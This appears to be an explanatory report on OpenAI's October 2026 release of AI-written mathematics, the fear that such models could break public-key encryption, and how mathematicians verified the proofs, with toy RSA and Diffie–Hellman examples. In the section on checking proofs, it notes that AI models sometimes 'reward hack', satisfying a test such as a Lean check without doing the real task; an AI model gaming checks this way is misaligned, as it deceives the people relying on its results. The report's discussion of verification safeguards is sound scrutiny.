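# The October 2026 warnings that AI mathematics could break public-key encryption

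## What public-key encryption protects and the mathematics it rests on

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Many of them settled problems that had been open for years. Cryptographers and people in finance then warned that similar models might find flaws in the mathematics behind public-key encryption, the technique that lets strangers communicate privately over the internet. Regulators, banks and technology firms began to prepare. By December the US government had said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but it had not said which cryptography was affected.

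- 20 July 2026: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and four universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that test how well AI models break ciphers, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.
- 28 July: Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a standard cipher.
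- About 1 August: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out, with one result on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards.
- August: Researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, an encryption scheme nearly 50 years old, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026).
- Early September: OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the subject of Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).
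- 6 October: OpenAI announced the 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.
- October: Cryptographers and finance figures warned about what such models might do to encryption.
- 30 November: Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting and no threat to cryptography in use, by the account of the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.
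- 2 December: The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified US systems to replace older encryption faster. In ONCD, NSA and CISA's *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.
- 3 December: The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian US standards, said that it remained confident in its newest encryption standards.
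- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that named no affected algorithm.
- 6 December: Reuters reported that the NSA had shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continued.

### Secret keys, public keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of digits, can read it. For most of history both sides needed the same key. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) gives the shift cipher as a simple example. With a key of 2, A becomes C and B becomes D, and the reader counts back two places to recover the message. Modern secret-key ciphers are far stronger. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST adopted in 2001. But two people still have to share the key before they can talk safely, and if they have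 no safe channel yet, they have to meet.

In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced a way round this. In public-key cryptography each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can see the public key and use it to lock a message, but only the matching secret key, which its owner never shares, can unlock it. The two keys are mathematically related, so an eavesdropper could in principle calculate the secret key from the public one. The system is safe only as long as that calculation would take too long to be worth starting.

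Public-key systems do two main jobs. One is key agreement, in which two computers that have never been in contact exchange some public numbers and each calculates the same secret number. An eavesdropper cannot calculate it. Public-key arithmetic is slow, so the computers use this secret number as the key for a fast secret-key cipher, such as AES, which encrypts the rest of the conversation.

The other job is the digital signature. The signer's computer first reduces the message to a hash, a short string of fixed length. Finding a second message with the same hash is extremely difficult, so the hash can stand in for the message. The computer then combines the hash with the secret key to produce a number, which is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one digit of the message is changed, and nobody without the secret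 key can produce a new signature that passes.

A connection to a secure website uses both. The site sends the browser its public key and a certificate, which is a statement that the key belongs to the site, signed by a company that the browser's makers trust. The browser checks the signatures to confirm that it has reached the real site. The two sides then agree on a key and use it with a secret-key cipher to encrypt everything they send afterward.

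A bank login uses this kind of connection. The signature protects the customer from sending a password to an impostor, and the agreed key encrypts the password in transit. An attacker who could calculate the bank's secret signing key could pose as the bank, and one who could break the key agreement could read sessions, including those recorded earlier.

Bitcoin works differently, because its payments are public. To spend bitcoin, the owner announces a payment and signs it with a scheme called ECDSA. Computers across the network each check the signature before accepting the payment into the shared record. No bank or password is involved, so anyone who steals or calculates the owner's secret key can sign valid payments and spend the money.

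Public-key encryption also protects phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Sound encryption alone does not make any of them safe, since an attacker who finds a message too hard to decrypt will usually try to steal it before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient opens it.

### RSA with small numbers

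In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, the first practical public-key system available to the public. Its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand with small numbers.

The owner picks two prime numbers, here 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55, the modulus. All further arithmetic is "modulo 55", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55. The owner also picks a public exponent, 3. The public key is the pair 55 and 3.

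To make the secret key, the owner subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 4 × 10 = 40. Three times the secret exponent must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The number 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81, which is 2 × 40 + 1.

Suppose that someone wants to send the owner the message 2. The sender raises it to the public exponent, 2³ = 8, and sends 8. The owner raises 8 to the power 27. Repeated squaring keeps the numbers small:

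- 8² = 64, which leaves 9
- 8⁴ is 9² = 81, which leaves 26
- 8⁸ is 26² = 676, which leaves 16
- 8¹⁶ is 16² = 256, which leaves 36

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the owner multiplies 36 × 16 × 9 × 8 = 41,472, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message, when divided by 55. The method works because any number that shares no factor with 55 gives 1 when raised to the 40th power, modulo 55. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 81. Since 81 = 40 + 40 + 1, the result is 1 × 1 × the message, modulo 55.

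The same keys can sign messages. To sign the message "2", the owner raises 2 to the secret power 27, divides the result by 55 and keeps the remainder, 18. Anyone can cube 18 to get 5,832, find that dividing it by 55 leaves a remainder of 2, and conclude that the holder of the secret exponent approved the message.

An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and the encrypted message 8. If the eavesdropper can split 55 into 5 and 11, the rest follows exactly as it did for the owner: 4 × 10 = 40, then a search for the number that pairs with 3, then 27. From that moment the eavesdropper can read every message to the owner and sign anything in the owner's name. Without the two primes there is no obvious way to learn the 40. With 55 the factoring takes a second. A common size for a real modulus is 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits; a laptop multiplies two primes of the necessary size almost instantly,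 while Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the time for an ordinary computer to solve such problems at perhaps billions of years. (Real systems also pad each message with extra data. In the toy version, 2³ is smaller than 55, so anyone could simply take the cube root of 8.)

### Three families of hard problem

Factoring is the oldest of the problems on which public-key systems rest. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that people have studied it for about 350 years. He says that RSA "probably" depends on it. Factoring the modulus is enough to break RSA, but nobody has proved that it is the only way.

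The second family is the discrete logarithm. It is easy to calculate that 5⁶ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Finding the exponent 6 from 5, 23 and 8 is the discrete logarithm problem, and no fast method for solving it with large numbers on ordinary computers is public. Diffie and Hellman's key agreement uses this problem directly. Suppose Alice secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8, while Bob secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 would need one of the secret exponents to calculate the shared number 2.

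Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplication with a rule for adding points on a curve. The public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to recover that number. This version of the problem seems to be harder at the same key size, so a 256-bit elliptic-curve key can provide security for which RSA needs thousands of bits. Websites, messaging apps and Bitcoin use elliptic curves for this reason.

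The third family uses lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, described by a few arrows that reach every point when added and subtracted in whole-number amounts. Many sets of arrows describe the same grid, and some are much less helpful than others. For instance, (7, 5) and (4, 3) generate the ordinary square grid, though this is hard to see from the arrows themselves. Three of the first minus five of the second gives (1, 0), one of the shortest arrows in the grid. Finding a short arrow is easy in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions, starting from long and badly skewed arrows, no known method does it in a reasonable time. Lattice cryptography relies on that difficulty. Designers often use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity allows much smaller keys but also gives attackers another feature they could exploit.

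No one has proved that any of the three problems is hard. A proof that factoring is hard would also prove that P ≠ NP, settling the most famous open problem in computer science. Theorists do have conditional results, which start from another unproved assumption, usually P ≠ NP. One of OpenAI's ten results from the summer shows that even approximate answers to a central lattice question, the closest vector problem, are hard to find within certain bounds. But theorems of this type show that some instances of a problem are hard, while cryptography has the stronger requirement that almost every key a computer generates at random be hard to break.

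Confidence that these problems are hard therefore comes from failed attempts to solve them. Able people, many with strong reasons to succeed, have tried for a very long time to factor large numbers, and have published only methods that remain too slow. This is good evidence that factoring is hard, but the failures may also reflect the limits of the people who tried, and newer schemes have been tested less. SIKE, a scheme based on a different branch of mathematics, had passed NIST's early rounds of evaluation when researchers showed in 2022 that an ordinary PC could break it in about an hour. According to AI Frontiers, nothing rules out someone finding a fast algorithm tomorrow. An AI system that searches harder than people have, or tries approaches they missed, could undermine this confidence.

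Cryptographers call a scheme broken when an attack beats its intended strength, even if the attack would still take too long to be practical. Schneier (2026) made this point twice in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, where he inferred from the NSA's December guidance that someone had weakened the elliptic curves in common use.

### The quantum threat and the replacement standards

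The first two families were already known to be vulnerable to quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and find discrete logarithms, including those on elliptic curves. Quantum computers work with qubits, physical units that can hold combinations of 0 and 1. They gain most on problems with a hidden repetition, and are not faster at everything. RSA contains such a repetition. In the toy system, the powers of 2 modulo 55 return to 1 after 20 steps and then repeat, and knowing the length of such a cycle is generally enough to find the factors. For a real modulus the cycle is far too long to count step by step, but a quantum computer could find its length without doing so. Discrete logarithms contain a similar repetition. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for the lattice problems that cryptographers use.

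No existing machine is large enough to do this, but estimates of the size needed have fallen steeply. Physics World traces the figure for RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus from tens of millions of qubits several years ago to a million, then to 100,000 by February 2026, and then to 10,000 in a design from the start-up Oratomic. A machine of that last size would need 120 years to break RSA and three years to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, which would be the easier target because its keys are short. With 26,000 qubits, Oratomic's estimate for the curve drops to ten days. Google's researchers calculated that 500,000 qubits of another type could break the curve in 18 minutes; their best processor had 105. Predictions of how soon anyone can build such machines vary widely, and the lower estimates depend on hardware that nobody has yet put together.

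The official response began in 2015, when the NSA advised organisations that had not yet moved from RSA to elliptic curves, a move it had urged in 2005, to save their money and wait for algorithms that could resist quantum computers. Nobody had yet standardised any. NIST called for proposals in 2016, let cryptographers around the world attack the candidates in public, and issued its first three standards in 2024. The standards cover post-quantum cryptography, meaning systems that run on ordinary computers and that their designers expect to withstand quantum ones. ML-KEM, for agreeing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use structured lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, builds signatures out of hash functions and does not depend on any of the three families.

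The designers of these standards had quantum computers in mind, so the standards may not also protect against a very good AI mathematician. The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier, who would have expected the post-quantum schemes to be more exposed to AI because they are newer and cryptographers have studied them less. NIST (2026) partly addressed this concern on 3 December, when it said that it had assessed Anthropic's lattice research and remained confident in the standards. As Soghoian observed, the statement does not seem to cover the discoveries that companies disclosed privately. One practical hedge is to run an elliptic-curve key agreement and ML-KEM side by side and combine the results, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Many web connections already do this.

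The reason for acting before any attack exists is a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an eavesdropper stores encrypted conversations and waits for a way to read them. If a method is found in fifteen years, today's conversations could be read too, and no later upgrade can protect copies that have already been taken. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data for this purpose now. Slow replacement adds to the problem, since NIST estimates that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. If a system takes ten years to convert and its files must stay private for 25 years, its current encryption needs to hold for 35.

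How much this matters depends on the secret. According to SMBlog, the NSA wants to protect some material for 75 years or more, while Bellovin is happy for anyone to read his shopping history by then. Signatures mostly avoid the problem because a forger has to act while people still trust the key. Forging a bank's signature in 2045 will not let anyone into a login from 2026. That may be why the US executive order of June 2026 set a deadline of 2030 for replacing key agreement and 2031 for signatures (Matishak and Martin, 2026, in *Feds*). A mathematical discovery would expose stored data just as a quantum computer would, but the attack could run on machines that people already own, so outsiders would have no hardware programme to watch for warning.

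### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Many of OpenAI's October results came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Mathematicians normally write for human readers and leave out steps a colleague can fill in. In Lean, the author writes the statement and the full proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. When Lean accepts a proof, the reasoning is almost certainly correct, but the statement may still be wrong. If someone types "greater than 0" where the original problem had "greater than 1", Lean will accept a valid proof of a different theorem, and somebody has to compare the two versions to notice. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched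 the original problems.

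## What OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 and how it was checked

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and the model wrote the 722 manuscripts that the company published on 6 October. OpenAI sorted them into 372 results. The release matters for encryption mainly because it shows that a machine can solve many problems that able people had failed to solve. Confidence in public-key systems rests on the failure of such people to solve certain problems.

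### How the model produced the results

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, meaning one copy of the model working alone. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that reasons longest. Leech and colleagues estimate that this amounts to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, at a price of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

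That is much less than OpenAI spent on its previous effort. In September the same model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for that one problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

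The three-hour average covers only the problems the model solved. If each failed attempt also took three hours, OpenAI used a total of about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result. At the prices above, that would be roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per result, still less than a mathematician's salary for the months or years such problems usually take.

OpenAI's notes in the repository say that a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, described below, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. The model's failures are therefore hard to interpret, since a problem that one agent failed to solve in three hours might be solved by a thousand agents. Noam Brown of OpenAI similarly said of the August results that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each, according to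 thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

### Why 722 manuscripts make 372 results

OpenAI grouped related manuscripts into families and counted each family as one result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, with 73 papers in total, and 37 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, with 50 papers. One family contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and separate papers on several optimisation problems to which the conjecture applies. Some other families contain a single paper, and the average across the whole release is just under two papers per family.

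A result here need not be a full solution. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones, with about 37 results in neither group. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, in which the model refuted a general claim by finding an exception. A computer can sometimes find an exception by searching through many cases, but a general proof needs an argument that covers all of them.

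The subjects vary widely. One paper shows that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Another is about Snaky, a game related to noughts and crosses. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results on a list of the 500 most important open problems, though AI models ranked the problems. None of the 372 solves a Millennium Prize Problem, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) noted, but OpenAI reported advances related to three of the five that were still open.

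### Three of the results

**The Unique Games theorem.** A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, in which each rule connects two unknowns so that knowing either one gives the other. Suppose that x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and that counting past 2 returns to 0. The rules are that y is one more than x, z is one more than y, and x is one more than z. Starting from x = 0 gives y = 1, z = 2 and x = 0 again, so all three rules hold. If the last rule instead makes x *two* more than z, starting from x = 0 gives x = 1, a contradiction. No other starting value works either, so at most two of the rules can hold.

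A player can easily find out whether every rule in such a puzzle can hold by trying each value for one unknown and following the rules from there. When some rules have to fail, finding out how many can hold is much harder. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, if the unknowns have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. The conjecture also covers more extreme pairs of percentages. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

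OpenAI's model proved the conjecture by giving a fast procedure that turns any logical formula of a standard type into a unique game. Nearly all the game's rules can hold at once if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, and hardly any can if no choice does. Anyone who could quickly tell these two kinds of game apart could therefore quickly decide whether such a formula can be satisfied, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

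The theorem settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many practical problems. One example is Max-Cut, where the task is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the theorem answers a thirty-year-old question by showing that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The same family of papers includes a direct proof of this that does not use the Unique Games theorem.

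**Randomness and small memories.** A computer with "logarithmic space" can read its input any number of times but has working memory for only a few counters. For an input with a million items, one counter takes 20 binary digits. Coin flips can help such a machine find out, for example, whether a maze with a million junctions has a route from the entrance to the exit. It can wander at random, storing only its position and step count. If a route exists, it will almost certainly have reached the exit after enough steps. A machine that follows a fixed rule with so little memory could walk in circles.

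In 2004 Omer Reingold found a fixed rule that works for mazes. OpenAI's model proved more generally that a machine without coin flips can solve any problem that a randomised machine of this kind can solve, with the same order of memory, although it may take longer. Theorists write this as L = BPL. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that nobody had seriously doubted this, but a group of researchers had been working to prove it.

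**Faster multiplication.** The method children learn at school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For two numbers with *n* digits this takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the length quadruples the work. The best earlier methods took about *n* log *n* steps, where log *n* is roughly the number of times you can halve *n* before reaching 1. With these, doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work. They rely on a procedure called the Fourier transform, and since the 1960s nobody had found a way to compute it in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps.

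The model got below *n* log *n* for both multiplication and the Fourier transform, but only by a tiny margin. In Aaronson's account, the new running time replaces log *n* with log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers a billion digits long, that would save far less than a billionth of the work, before counting any extra overhead in the new method. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it soon and knew of no direct practical implications of any result in the release, but he did expect practical uses to follow once mathematicians had understood the ideas. The result matters for theory because many people had taken *n* log *n* for the natural limit.

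### How much of it is correct

For many of the results the best evidence is a proof in Lean. OpenAI said that it had formalised 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Three of the original 722 manuscripts had gone by then. Because a family of four papers might have one certificate or four, the share of the 372 problems with a computer-checked solution may not be 42%, and could be a good deal higher. In August OpenAI had supplied a certificate for each of its ten results.

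OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and on 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. Lean rejects a step with a wrong sign, so such errors are mainly a risk in manuscripts without a certificate.

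OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the manuscripts. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 repairs in it besides the three withdrawals, and they considered this normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. Seventeen problems in 722 manuscripts is a little over 2%. But the count includes only errors that somebody has noticed, and hardly anyone had read the proofs. On 7 October Aaronson wrote that, as far as he could tell, humans understood almost none of them yet.

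Some of the results depend on others, so an error in one can also invalidate another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This question is a famous variant of one that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new theorems from the release, and a mistake in either would invalidate it. Nobody had confirmed either theorem when Leech and colleagues wrote.

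There is much stronger evidence for the theorem about the zeta function. The zeros of this function that determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced all lie in a vertical strip, between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on its centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions along the edges. The model proved in 199 pages that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is empty. The proof passed a check in Lean, which someone outside OpenAI repeated. The formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, so a mismatch with the original problem is unlikely.

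Human checking is slower, partly because the papers are badly written. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, could not read the manuscript without help from AI, according to Aaronson, her husband. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to state two of the central claims, which it pieced together from different parts of the paper. Later in October four mathematicians set up a public project to rewrite the manuscripts and complete their citations (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *oai-math-revised*). They invited anyone from students to professors to take part and asked for volunteers to review each subject.

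### What the success rates measure

The 372 results from about 4,000 problems amount to a success rate of 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. OpenAI had reported 45% in September. Leech and colleagues note the drop, which looks odd for one company within a few weeks.

The two figures cannot come from similar tests, because at 45% the model would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000 problems. The lists of problems probably differed, since a company can get nearly any success rate by choosing easier or harder problems, and the effort spent on each problem may have differed too. The only figure for August is a rumour, passed on by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be 2%. It would be a mistake to read a trend from these three numbers.

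The 9% has a similar weakness as a forecast. It is an average over problems and a level of effort that OpenAI chose, so it does not give the chance that the model would solve a particular problem outside the list. The 90 results on the ranking of 500 important problems make up 18% of that ranking, twice the overall rate, so a problem's fame does not seem to have made the model less likely to solve it.

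### From August to November

Following the same problems over time gives a better idea of the pace of progress. In August an early version of Astra proved ten results, including a new lower bound on the number of operations in any formula for the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers and resembles the more familiar determinant. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. The October release included a further bound comparing the permanent with the determinant, a way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables in about *n*^2.25 steps, and the theorem that the zeta function has no zeros in a quarter of its critical strip. All three were partial answers to larger questions that AI had helped to settle by the end of November. On 23 November first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no method can calculate the permanent with a number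 of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially; Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A day later OpenAI released a proof that 2.25, or 9/4, is the best possible exponent for multiplying tables, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved with AI the same month.

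### What OpenAI did not publish

The record is strong evidence that, by the autumn of 2026, an AI model could settle well-known open problems in many fields at low cost and with little human guidance. The Lean certificates make the results hard to dismiss as plausible errors, and the November results show that the October ones were not a fluke. The record is much weaker evidence about how the model did this and where its limits are.

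OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. For the same ten, it also published summaries of the model's reasoning, which it called "reasoning traces". Leech and colleagues object to that name because a compressed summary is not a trace. For the other results, readers cannot tell how much help the prompt gave. A prompt that only states the problem and one that also suggests an approach would both count as a single prompt.

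The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. The complaint about failures is only partly fair, since the repository gives statistics on the number of problems attempted. His question about how the model used Lean is a better one. If the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, the mathematical ability is the model's own. If the model kept correcting its proofs in response to Lean's rejections, its success may depend on having an automatic checker, and it might do much worse on questions that have none. Marcus thought that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no generality, and that OpenAI's report did not give enough information to tell which.

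The most serious gap for anyone worried about encryption is that OpenAI has not named the 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve. Without their names, cryptographers cannot check whether any are close to the problems encryption relies on. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model tried to find a fast way to factor large numbers and failed, or whether OpenAI never asked it to.

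## How mathematicians judged the release

Mathematicians argued less about whether OpenAI's model could solve hard problems than about its proofs and OpenAI's role in producing them. Some complained that nobody understood the proofs. Others objected to how OpenAI had published them, or thought a company should not be doing this work at all.

### Reading the Unique Games proof

Dana Moshkovitz opened the model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on the evening of 6 October and texted her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published her messages the next day. She told him the paper read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She said it named earlier theorems without explaining how they could help, even though other known results seemed to show that they couldn't, and that many of its citations were irrelevant.

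Moshkovitz's main difficulty was with the device at the centre of the proof. Proofs in this area usually involve writing out a solution with so much repetition that a checker can tell whether it is genuine by reading only a few symbols. The author then has to prove that a genuine solution nearly always passes the check and that anything far from genuine usually fails it. A human author would normally state both claims early on, but Moshkovitz needed GPT-6 Astra to piece them together.

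The standard ways to add the repetition are the long code and the short code. The model used neither and instead invented a recursive construction, which she described as "alien craziness". After one evening, she could see that this central idea was new, but not why anyone would think of it. She still thought there might be a proof using a third code, the half-space code, which she considers natural.

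She took the paper seriously, writing that mathematicians had a lot to learn "from the aliens". She could also imagine a heavenly future for people with creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. Aaronson added that she could feel vindicated, since she had always believed the conjecture while many of her colleagues doubted it.

Other readers were less patient. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". His complaint was about the writing, and a badly written proof can still be correct. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and the reply described the proof as a serious hallucination.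 That is weak evidence against the proof, because she was using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the one that wrote it.

### Checking a proof that nobody understands

Lean can check a proof without any explanation of what the author had in mind, roughly as you could follow a list of 10,000 turns through a city you have never visited. You can confirm at each corner that the turn is possible and arrive at the right address, but you will not have learned why the route goes that way, whether there is a shorter one, or how to get anywhere else.

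Mathematicians also want to understand the ideas in a proof, because they often help with the next problem. Lean does not provide that understanding, and it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the one they meant to prove.

Some people held that any paper with Lean code must be correct. Others were sceptical, pointing out that Lean had recently had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, and that AI models sometimes "reward hack", which means satisfying a test without doing the task behind it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that when an AI has written the code, somebody has to run certain tests on it first. As of 12 November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's release.

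One reason to be careful is that Lean's definitions can differ from those of ordinary arithmetic. In Lean the natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction among them stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* is true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean, because when *n* is 0 the left side equals 1. Someone who carelessly translates a conjecture containing such a subtraction into Lean may get a valid disproof that uses only the case of zero and has nothing to do with the real problem.

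One safeguard is to put the theorem's statement alone in a short "challenge file". A person reads the file, and a program called comparator checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. This works well for a short statement in familiar terms, like the theorem about the zeta function, but is much harder if the definitions are new.

The best-documented example comes from a separate OpenAI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were mainly checking whether the formal definitions matched the ones physicists and mathematicians use. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's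 formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed.

So the mismatch was real, but the result still held. Five experts needed several weeks to establish this for one theorem, and the October release has hundreds. HumanLean, which flags mismatches between AI proofs and their formal statements, may help. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reported on 4 December that a test on nine papers had found no errors, but nine papers are too few to say much about the whole release.

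### Credit, and the advisory group

OpenAI was already in a dispute over credit when it published the 722 manuscripts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year using several AI models to work on equations of fluid flow. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster said he and Alpöge obtained key results on related equations on 15 August and verified the first AI-generated proof in Lean a week later. OpenAI said it began its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and had its Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September.

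Information Age reported that the two men accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this, and Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, also reported that the company denied any ties to other research. Even by OpenAI's account, though, a rumour prompted the work. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem is a good reason to spend heavily on it, but the usual citation rules don't cover how to credit such a rumour.

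Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration on 11 September warning that competition among AI companies could damage the subject. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

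Some mathematicians suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, answered that only the nine members took part in its discussions and that, apart from confidentiality, they had signed nothing that restricted what they could say in public. The group's first advice supports him, since it opened with a request that AI companies stop doing what OpenAI was doing.

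That advice, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), appeared on 29 September, after more than 600 people answered a survey. The members did not endorse testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. They expected companies to continue anyway, so they also set out how to publish the results. The table compares their main requests with what OpenAI did a week later.

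| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Called it important to continue |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Released papers that some specialists could not follow, and promised better ones in future |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a log of changes, and said it was exploring alternatives |
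| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results and an average for computing, and described the model only as an internal one |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for many results and promised more |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | Gave statistics on the number of attempts |
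| Pay for work on human understanding, with existing nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

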